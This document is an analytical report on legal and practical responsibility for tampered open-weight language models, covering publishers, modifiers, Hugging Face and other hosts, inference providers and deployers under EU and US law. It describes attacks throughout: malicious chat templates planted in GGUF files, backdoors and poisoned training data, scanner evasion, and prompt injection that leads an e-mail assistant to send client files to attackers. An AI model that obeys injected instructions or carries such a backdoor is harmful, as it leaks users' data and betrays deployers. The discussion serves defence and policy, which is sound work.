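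AB 2013 has no size threshold and expressly treats fine-tuning as a possible substantial modification. It therefore covers many people the other laws omit, perhaps even a volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model. But it requires only a high-level summary of the training data, sets no penalty of its own and is hard to enforce against an account with no known owner. A modifier who changes only the chat template might have no new training data to summarise.

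### Should publishers owe more?

One argument for stronger duties is that publishers know more about their models than deployers do. A publisher knows its training data, or at least where it came from, and can run a thorough injection test once. Otherwise, thousands of deployers each have to do this work themselves with far less knowledge, and most won't. Voluntary disclosure has not solved this, since most model pages on Hugging Face don't name a training dataset.

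The duty for modifiers could be small. Compression software could automatically save the settings that Liu and Tsai found missing, and a modifier could publish them with the hash of the original weights and a sentence about any change to the template. Anyone could then check the claim that a file is a plain compressed copy, at least for its weights and template.

Opponents can reply that even small legal duties are a heavy burden on volunteers. Someone who compresses models in their spare time, unpaid and without a lawyer, might stop if a mistake on a form could lead to a fine. Users would then have fewer compressed models to choose from, and perhaps fewer made by careful people. The European Commission makes a related argument for its one-third threshold, which is meant to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

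A second objection is that disclosure duties miss people who cause harm deliberately. The owner of an account like Mir2k would ignore a disclosure form or lie on it. This objection is largely right, and no disclosure rule is likely to stop a determined attacker. Such rules are better suited to inherited and accidental weaknesses, which the publisher or modifier has no reason to hide.

Both objections are weaker if the duty depends on downloads instead of computation. A rule that applied only to accounts with very many downloads would cover the few organisations whose repackaged copies make up a large share of all downloads, and it would exempt almost every hobbyist. It would have missed November's malicious files, which had few downloads. But if most popular copies came with claims that anyone could check, a file like the small firm's, with little on its page beyond the original model's name,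 would look more suspicious than it does now. A false claim would also give a victim or prosecutor something definite to disprove, whereas today a modifier can usually say nothing.

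## What hosting platforms owe

A host decides who can upload models, what visitors see and how quickly to remove bad files, though it doesn't train or alter the models itself. Hugging Face scans uploads for conventional malware and has removed malicious models after researchers reported them. Under its terms, uploaders are responsible for their files and downloaders use them at their own risk. EU and US law generally don't require a host to search for tampered models, although a host in the EU can lose its legal protection if it ignores an illegal file it knows about.

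### What a host controls

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and name a repository after someone else's model. KIberblick reports that the Mir2k account had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably to catch people searching for them on release. The Hacker News reports that the repository that imitated an OpenAI model in May 2026 copied the original's description almost word for word.

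The host also publishes the signals people use to judge a stranger's model, such as download counts, likes and a list of trending models. The imitation reached the top of that list. An account's age is not a reliable sign either. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Hugging Face pages, created in November 2026, that led visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. The attackers used 175 accounts, most of them opened the year before, so a rule against brand-new accounts would have missed most of the pages.

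Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to websites' terms. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This can warn other visitors, but it also alerts the uploader, who can change the files before anyone examines them. The Mir2k account rewrote its templates twice in about nine hours, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

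The chip maker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In December the purchase was still incomplete and under scrutiny by the US justice authorities, according to *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's head of product and growth, told Clubic that the sale changes nothing for users.

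### What Hugging Face checks

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning* (July 2026), the site scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time an uploader changes a repository, and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file. Cisco has announced that it will provide this scanning with an updated version of ClamAV. The malware analysis service VirusTotal (2025) has also connected its analysis to the site.

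| Check | What it looks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any file | New or disguised malware; instructions written in plain language |
| Picklescan | Malicious code in pickle files, an older format that can run code when opened | Other file formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Malicious code in model files | Harmful behaviour that needs no code |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and access keys that an uploader left in a file | Anything harmful to the downloader |

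Hugging Face e-mails the uploader if TruffleHog finds a working key. Some code in model files is harmless, so JFrog's program analyses what the code does before raising an alarm, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains.

The antivirus scan may not cover large files. KIberblick reported on 29 November that Hugging Face's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB, but the July page mentions no limit. A 2 GB limit would exclude many of the GGUF files people download, since a model with 9 billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up more than that even at 2 bits per weight.

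None of these descriptions mentions chat templates. Clubic's December article lists malware and data leaks among the things Hugging Face looks for, and mentions the platform's move to Safetensors, a file format that can't run code. But Düzgün notes that Safetensors models carry the same kind of template in a separate file. Hugging Face's new security service, Nightwatch, doesn't address this problem, because it monitors paying business customers' accounts for suspicious activity.

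Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post, and ConductAtlas found the same clause in the May 2026 version. Uploads must not be misleading or unlawful, and Hugging Face may remove them at its discretion. For a free service, the 2022 terms cap the company's liability at $50, except for fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Leaving a file online for weeks after a clear warning would be easier to call gross negligence than failing to read the file's template.

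### How hosts and software makers answered warnings

In June 2025 Pillar Security warned Hugging Face that its website displayed the chat template of only the first GGUF file in a repository, so altered templates in the other files stayed hidden. According to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), Hugging Face replied a week later that this was a question of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would take the point into account in future versions.

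LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, received a similar report on 20 June. It replied the same day, saying that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing trusted ones.

The only public account of these replies comes from Pillar, which sells a product that flags such files. If the account is accurate, LM Studio expects users to vet models themselves, and Hugging Face's terms imply much the same. But this was hard in mid-2025, because Hugging Face's page might show the wrong template and LM Studio's download screen showed none. Users would have had to inspect each file's header separately.

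Hugging Face responded differently to malicious code. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that used damaged pickle files to get past Picklescan. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The models had apparently been online for more than eight months and looked more like a researcher's experiment than a real attack.

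Early accounts differ on whether November's malicious GGUF files were still online because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five repositories online on 27 November. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy, and KIberblick confirmed this a day later. 黃 adds that Hugging Face acted after someone notified it. The download count rose by 379 to 2,807 after Düzgün's report, so about one in seven downloads came after the public warning.

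Ollama was slower. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama's site with 173 downloads. Ollama does not appear to have replied publicly, and it is unclear whether the company has removed the copy. Any host could automatically compare its files' hashes with those of known malicious files, although an attacker can evade this check by changing a single byte.

### When EU law expects a host to act

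Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that users upload if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly to remove it or block access after finding out. When a victim claims damages, the host also counts as knowing if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

General awareness that some uploads are malicious doesn't count as knowledge of a particular file. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store, so the Act doesn't require Hugging Face to scan every model. Article 7 lets a host scan voluntarily without losing its protection from liability for that reason alone. But in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a host can learn of illegal activity through its own investigations. A host that labels a file as malware and leaves it online would therefore struggle to argue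 that it didn't know about the file.

Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A host is considered to know about the content if a careful host could tell from the report that the content is illegal, without a detailed legal analysis. Düzgün's report would probably meet that standard, since it identified the files and showed how they delivered a trojan. A report that a model follows injected instructions unusually often probably wouldn't, because such a weakness is not illegal in itself and often has an innocent cause. The procedure therefore works much better for malicious templates than for weaknesses trained into the weights.

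A host that loses its protection isn't automatically liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law. Hugging Face appears to accept that the Act applies to it. According to ConductAtlas, its content policy names a contact point for EU authorities and gives EU users a way to dispute its moderation decisions.

### Section 230 and model files

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this protection even when the service had been warned. A US victim therefore gains less from notifying a host than an EU victim does. The protection doesn't apply to federal criminal law.

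No court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to model files. A host can argue that a GGUF file uploaded by a user is information from another person, like an uploaded video. A victim might reply that the file is a defective product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over a laptop battery that another company sold on its site, because her claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale, not anything it had published. But Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment, while Hugging Face usually distributes model files for free.

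It is also unclear how far Section 230 protects a host's own statements and recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other courts have read the protection more broadly. Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, Section 230 might protect Hugging Face for storing a malicious model but not for promoting it on a trending list or giving it a badge that calls it safe. Even where Section 230 doesn't apply, the victim would have to show that the host had a legal duty and broke it.

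### Companies that run the model for customers

An inference provider runs models on its own computers and sells access to their answers. It often chooses which models to offer and may compress them to save money. The customer usually doesn't receive the model file.

| | Host that stores files | Inference provider with its own catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the file | The uploader and the downloader | The provider |
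| Who controls compression and the template | The uploader, until the downloader changes them | The provider |
| What the customer can examine | The weights, template and hash | Usually only the answers |
| Usual relationship | Free download under general terms | Paid contract |

These differences weaken the provider's claim to a host's legal protection. The EU exemption covers information that a service stores at a user's request, not a model the provider selected itself. In the United States, a provider that compresses a model, sets its template and generates the answers can less easily argue that all of the content came from someone else.

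The distinction depends on the activity, so one company can fall into both categories. Hugging Face, for example, stores files for free and also sells a service that runs models. When a customer uploads a model and only rents computers to run it, the provider's role is closer to that of a storage service.

An inference provider can also do more to prevent harm, because it can compare the file with the publisher's original, replace the template and test the compressed version it runs. If the small firm had used such a provider for its e-mail assistant, it could have asked for the hash of the original weights, the type of compression and the text of the template. Without these details, the firm would know even less about the model than it does about the file it downloaded.

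### Should hosts do more?

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models. Checking a file once there can protect everyone who later downloads it; otherwise, each user has to repeat the check. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the organisations that adopt a model responsible for validating its origin and integrity. A large company may be able to do this, but a small firm probably can't.

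Chat templates are the easiest place for hosting platforms to start checking for planted weaknesses. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot inserted conditions. In April 2026, the GGUF files on Hugging Face contained 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. Software could do most of the work by comparing each template with the original publisher's and showing visitors any differences. People also change templates for legitimate reasons, such as fixing mistakes, so a difference would justify a closer look but not automatic removal.

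Critics can reply that such a check would miss a weakness in the weights. A host could test for general weaknesses by sending models injected instructions, and the cost might be manageable. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories in November. Running 50 ten-second tests on one file from each would take about 31,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $63,000 at $2 an hour, though large models would cost more. Interpreting the results would be harder, because many models that nobody has tampered with would also do badly. The tests would also miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

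A passed check can also make people too trusting. Help Net Security reproduces a screenshot of one of the malicious models from 2025 that Hugging Face's security scans had "cleared". A description of a 2026 conference talk, published by the software security organisation OWASP (2026), claims that the hub "itself launders trust". Hosts could reduce this problem by stating exactly what they checked, with a label such as "No known malware found; chat template not checked", which is more accurate than a green tick, though less reassuring.

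Software registries have some experience with these choices. Anyone can publish JavaScript packages on npm or Python packages on PyPI, and neither registry guarantees that a package is safe. PyPI requires publishers to use two-factor authentication, and its administrators can quarantine a suspicious package while they investigate. Neither registry lets publishers replace a file in a published version. Under that rule, Mir2k would have had to publish a new version to add its malicious template, and users who had pinned their software to the earlier version would not have received the change automatically.

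These measures don't stop every attack. In September 2025 attackers tricked the maintainer of several very popular npm packages into giving up his login details, including the second factor, and published malicious versions. Outsiders noticed the malicious code within hours, and the maintainer and npm removed those versions. People can also read chat templates, so hosts can expect similar help finding malicious ones, but much less help finding weaknesses trained into a model's weights.

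## What deployers owe

When an AI system causes damage, the deployer is usually the easiest party for a victim to find and sue. The victim normally knows the deployer's name and may be its customer, while whoever altered the model may have used an anonymous account. Publishers disclaim liability in their licences, and the law partly shields hosts. The deployer also chose the model and decided which files and tools it could use, so a court can judge those decisions without determining who tampered with the weights.

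### Software as a product in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

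The directive's definition of a manufacturer covers developers of AI systems, companies that put their own brand on someone else's product, and people who build a product for their own use. A company that sells an e-mail assistant under its own name is therefore the assistant's manufacturer, even if it downloaded the underlying model from a stranger.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and posting software in an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. But if a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who supplied it, is liable for the software's defects. A hobbyist who compresses models would probably owe nothing under the directive, while a company that sells an assistant containing the hobbyist's file would be liable for the whole product.

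The position of large publishers is less clear. Supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity, and the directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, which many open-weight models lack. A court might also have to decide whether weights on their own are software or only information, since the directive excludes information. This doubt does little to help a deployer, because a finished assistant is clearly software.

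A deployer that fine-tunes a model and sells the result may also count as its manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* says that training an AI system on a company's own data could be a substantial modification, which would make the company a manufacturer. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. This would be difficult to prove for a fine-tuned model, because training usually alters weights throughout the network.

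### Which losses count

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people, not companies, can claim under it. The table shows how these rules apply to an assistant that has obeyed an injected instruction.

| What happened | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Someone suffered an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The assistant damaged someone's property | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work |
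| The assistant deleted someone's family photographs | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
| The assistant deleted business records | No |
| The assistant sent confidential files to an outsider | Not by itself |
| The assistant paid money to a fraudster | Not by itself |

The last two rows describe the most likely results of prompt injection in an office. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents and reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by its agent. A contract may shift financial losses this way, subject to national law, but it cannot exclude liability for the damage the directive covers.

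The small firm might count as a manufacturer because it built its assistant for its own use, but the directive would not compensate its client for the forwarded files. If the files contained personal data, the client's main claim would be under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to protect such data with appropriate security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove the security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove it was appropriate. The firm would therefore have to explain why it let a model of unknown origin access and send client files.

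### How a claimant proves a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can make it defective, and a warning in the manual doesn't change that. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if a third party exploits the weakness, so the seller of a defective assistant can't shift the blame to whoever wrote the malicious e-mail.

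The seller could argue that every language model sometimes obeys injected instructions, so the public can't expect one that never does. A claimant could reply that the product is the whole assistant, not just the model. The seller could have prevented a stranger's e-mail from making the assistant delete a customer's photographs by not giving it the power to delete.

Normally, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

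- Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries that it has to prepare for the case.
- If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely.

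The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a technology that can make proof difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. A deployer that kept no records of its model therefore gains little from having nothing to disclose, because the claimant may find it easier to show excessive difficulty and the deployer has less evidence to respond with.

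A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Someone who sold a model with a well-hidden backdoor might try this defence, since scanners miss many kinds of backdoor. The defence would be weak for a malicious chat template, which anyone can read, and for a general weakness to prompt injection, which is easy to test for. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products.

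### Uneven progress in national law

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were running late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two countries that had finished, Hungary and Croatia, and 12 that had started. The other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

That count omits Germany's new act, published on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from people who are not being sued, such as suppliers and software providers. This could help a claimant get records from a known company that supplied the model, but it would help little against an anonymous account, and third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. In Austria, parliament had not yet received a government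 bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, the old national rules largely continue to apply. The new laws may also differ between countries. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, a change that favours claimants.

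For losses the directive doesn't cover, victims depend mainly on data protection law, contracts and national rules on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back.

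The United Kingdom still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the Commission's final recommendations.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

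The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. This duty expressly covers free and open-source components that weren't supplied commercially.

The Act doesn't prescribe one procedure. Its recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running further security tests, depending on the risk. The first two checks suit conventional software better than a model file. A compressed copy from an unknown account may never receive an update, and a vulnerability database won't list a trigger that nobody has found. The manufacturer would have to rely more on its own tests and on limiting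 what the model can do.

The Act doesn't cover a firm that builds an assistant only for its own staff, because the firm doesn't sell the assistant. A firm that sold the same assistant to other companies would have duties under the Act.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses a system in their work, and a "provider" is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Article 15 requires providers to protect high-risk systems against attacks, including, where appropriate, poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

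A company that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model and uses the tool itself would be both provider and deployer. It could not meet the provider's duty just by noting that the model's history is unknown.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties, so most of the rules start at different times.

| Rule | Starts |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
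| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including due diligence on components | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

### Negligence in the United States

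The United States has no federal equivalent of these rules, so a victim who has no contract with the deployer would often have to sue for negligence. The victim must show that the deployer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Foreseeability affects both the deployer's duty and the causal link to the harm. Government agencies have published warnings about prompt injection, so a deployer can hardly call it unforeseeable. If the deployer could foresee that someone might hijack the assistant through an e-mail, the claimant usually doesn't have to show that the deployer foresaw the exact route, such as a weakness planted by an unknown modifier. The attacker's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the deployer, because that crime may be the risk the deployer should have guarded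 against.

Courts disagree about whether this duty extends to personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had a duty to take reasonable care of employee data stored on its internet-connected computers, even though criminals had stolen the data. A year later, Georgia's highest court rejected a general duty to protect personal information in a case about data that a state agency had accidentally disclosed.

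Some courts assess care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Since a precaution rarely removes all the risk, P is better read as the reduction in probability that it achieves.

Suppose a leak would cost $200,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year. If blocking the assistant from sending files to new addresses reduces the chance to 0.2%, the block saves an average of 0.018 × $200,000 = $3,600 a year. If the block costs $1,000, it is justified under the formula. A specialist examination of the weights that costs $50,000 and reduces the chance to 1.5% saves only $1,000 a year. On these invented figures, a court would expect the small firm to limit the assistant's permissions but not to pay for the examination.

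No US court appears to have decided whether a deployer is negligent when someone hijacks its AI agent through prompt injection. In the best-known related decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case involved no attack and only a small sum, but courts would probably be similarly sceptical of a deployer who blamed the model.

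### Choosing and checking a model

Official guidance already covers models that lack a clear history. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries advise organisations to inspect imported models in a secure environment before using them, and to check their origin with hashes and signatures. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells organisations that use a poorly documented model to justify that choice in writing, assess the risk and add protective measures. Neither document binds private companies, but a court could treat either as evidence of what a careful deployer does.

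For the small firm, these checks would come to the following:

1. Download the model from the publisher's own account. If the publisher offers no compressed version, the firm can compress the original weights itself, which takes much less memory than running them.
2. Record the exact version and its hash, and keep a private copy. The assistant should load that copy and never fetch the latest version automatically.
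3. Load the publisher's chat template from a separate file instead of using the one in the download.
4. If only a stranger's copy is available, compare its behaviour with the parent's, using the same injected e-mails.
5. Keep the results, along with the reasons for choosing the model, and repeat the tests before any change.

The third step removes the risk from a modifier's altered template, provided that the program uses the separate file. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the publisher's. They warn that this comparison would raise many false alarms in large organisations, which often customise templates for legitimate reasons. A small firm that has changed nothing doesn't have that problem and can reject a template that differs.

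Where no original is available for comparison, they suggest searching for a template that goes through the messages, checks the user's text for a particular phrase and then adds a system message. This won't catch an attacker who disguises the pattern.

A deployer can also use the template for protection. Fogel and colleagues tested together a template containing safety instructions and a system prompt written for the same purpose. On average, this raised the models' refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5%, and the models still answered every harmless request in the test. The method helps against hostile users, but not against tampering in the model file. Fogel and colleagues also cite research showing that the wrong format can weaken a model's refusals, so anyone who writes their own template should keep the publisher's role markers.

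### Designs that assume a hostile model

All these checks can miss a weakness in the weights, so it is more important to limit the damage a hostile model could do. Many designs against prompt injection don't do this, because they treat documents as untrustworthy but trust the model.

One such design divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and decides which steps to take. A separate reading model, which has no tools, extracts facts from e-mails and documents. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break set rules. If u is the user's request, T the chat template and M the planning model, then

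plan = M(T(u))

The untrusted documents don't appear in this formula, so an instruction in an e-mail can't add a step to the plan. But if someone has altered M or T, which do appear in it, the plan itself can include sending a client's files to the attacker. A rule that allows messages only to addresses from the user's request might not help, because software that trusts the planner can treat an address the planner inserted as one the user supplied.

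In benchmark tests by Fogel and colleagues, marking outside text as data did nothing to stop an altered template, which shows that simpler defences have the same weakness. The tests didn't include a system that separates planning from reading, so the conclusion that such a system fails against a hostile planner comes only from its design.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) claims more broadly that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. This depends on how neatly real attacks fit into layers, and a single author sorted them. The claim also concerns only detection, and a limit on permissions can stop an action without detecting the attack.

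What matters is whether the control depends on the model's cooperation. The table compares some common ones for an e-mail assistant.

| Control | Injected e-mail, honest model | Hostile model or template |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside text | Helps somewhat | Little or no protection |
| Filter on incoming e-mail | Stops some attacks | Misses instructions in the template and behaviour trained into the weights |
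| Separate planning and reading models | Keeps the e-mail from changing the plan | Fails if the planner is hostile |
| The model checks its own actions | Unreliable | Worthless |
| The mail server allows only approved recipients | Stops files going to new addresses | Same |
| A person approves each message | Works if the person checks carefully | Same, if ordinary software shows the real recipient and attachments |
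| The assistant can open only one client's files | Limits what can leak | Same |

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) recommends that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. A deployer that can't vouch for its model should treat the model itself as untrustworthy. By the same logic, the agent should have only one of the other two properties unless a person approves its actions.

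The firm could rebuild its assistant so that ordinary software, not the model, looks up the sender's address and opens only that client's folder, or no folder if the address is unfamiliar. The model would write a draft without network access, and an employee would send it to the address in the firm's records. An e-mail with white text from an unknown sender could still produce a strange draft, but the model would have no client files to disclose.

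A hostile model could still write a wrong deadline into a draft or hide private data in a link, and an employee in a hurry might miss either. Displaying drafts as plain text makes hidden links easier to see, but someone who knows the case has to catch errors in the content.

### What a small deployer can manage

Small deployers can reasonably object that much of this is beyond them. A firm with ten employees probably has nobody who can compress a model, read a template or design a fair comparison. Even among the software builders that Ajibode and colleagues surveyed, few said they inspect a base model themselves. Laws that require every user to investigate a model's history may lead to paperwork that nobody can check, or push small firms towards a few large suppliers.

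The objection is strongest against technical checks of the model and weaker against restricting permissions, which takes more familiar skills. Whoever manages the firm's e-mail can usually give the assistant its own account, limit which folders it can open and stop it from sending messages. These restrictions don't require knowing who trained the model, and they protect equally against planted and accidental weaknesses. In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C likewise favours limits enforced by ordinary software over relying on the model to recognise malicious text.

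Restrictions make the assistant less useful. If it writes 40 drafts a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the firm spends ten minutes a day on approvals, and people may start approving drafts without reading them. The firm could let the assistant send routine confirmations that contain no client data and check only the rest. If that is still too much work, the firm could get a smaller model directly from a known publisher, or not connect the assistant to its client files.

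## Who bears the loss when nobody disclosed anything

If the small firm's assistant forwards a client's files to an attacker, the client will probably turn to the firm first. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that whoever deploys the technology is generally liable, but may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model. This doesn't settle who should ultimately bear the loss, especially if the person who altered the model has disappeared or nobody altered it. The main principles for dividing responsibility agree on who should pay only when there is a saboteur whom the client can find and sue.

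### The principles and their critics

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the decisions they controlled. Publishers control training and release, hosts control what they show about a file's origin, and product builders control what the model can reach and whether a person approves its actions. Several of them can be responsible for one incident, because each had a separate chance to prevent it.

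His list of duties doesn't list modifiers separately. Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use when it can change a model's behaviour and risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who holds each layer of an AI system, so that whoever controls a layer is liable when it fails. None of this gives a court a formula for splitting a loss between a modifier who changed the weights and a firm that let the assistant send files.

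Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would place the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. If nobody knows who that is, they would place it on whoever could most easily bargain with that party. This can conflict with ordinary ideas of fault. In the Federalist Society's example, a household near a polluting factory might have to move even though it was bothering no one.

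Critics also doubt that courts can identify the cheapest avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* reports that Professor Rizzo considers the question too elusive when technology keeps changing, and prefers strict liability for its certainty. With AI, the necessary knowledge is also divided between developers and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while deployers choose the use but often have less technical skill.

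Under strict liability, whoever profits from the assistant pays for the damage it causes, however careful they were. The main advantage, according to Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, is that people have a reason to count the accidents that care doesn't prevent when they decide how much of a risky activity to do. Under a negligence rule, they owe nothing for those accidents, so a firm might connect its assistant to every mailbox it has, provided each connection met the standard of care. Under strict liability, it would have to weigh the extra leaks against the convenience.

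An article summarised by The ALI Adviser instead defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, partly because that rule takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. The publisher of a free model, for example, receives only a small part of the model's value to users.

Another approach is to ease the victim's burden of proof. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) supports evidence disclosure rules that would do this. A stronger version would presume fault in anyone who withheld a model's history. California's highest court did something similar in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the staff had hurt him, so the court required each of them to explain. An injured client knows equally little about who changed a model. But the staff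 in *Ybarra* had all been looking after the patient, while a hobbyist who compresses models has no relationship with the client.

A safe harbour would protect people who document their changes and sign their files, but existing proposals mostly cover researchers. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, would also protect research communities, and he explains why a wider safe harbour is hard to design. Protecting people who comply in good faith works for donated food because detailed safety codes make bad food fairly easy to recognise, but software has no equally mature codes.

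Choi also reports that US government contractors have faced little or no penalty for false statements about their software security. A safe harbour would therefore need real penalties for false documentation. It would also have to exclude anyone who knew of the weakness, since a saboteur could sign a file as well.

### The same leak under four findings

Suppose the leak costs the client $200,000, and a court has established how the weakness arose. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under each principle. These are inferences, since the principles' supporters don't discuss this case.

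| Principle | A known modifier planted it | An unknown modifier planted it | The publisher unknowingly used poisoned data | Nobody tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Modifier for the change, firm for the access it gave | Firm for the access; no rule for the missing person's share | Publisher for its data, firm for the access | Mainly the firm |
| Cheapest prevention | Modifier | Firm, or the host if a simple check would have caught it | Publisher if a reasonable check would have worked, otherwise firm | Firm |
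| Strict liability for whoever profits | Firm, which can then pursue the modifier | Firm | Firm, and perhaps a commercial publisher | Firm |
| Burden on whoever withheld the history | Modifier | The missing modifier, so nobody pays | Publisher, unless its records show reasonable care | Possibly the innocent person who compressed the file |
| Safe harbour | No protection for the modifier | Protects a publisher that signed the original | Protects the publisher if it documented its data | Protects a modifier who documented the compression |

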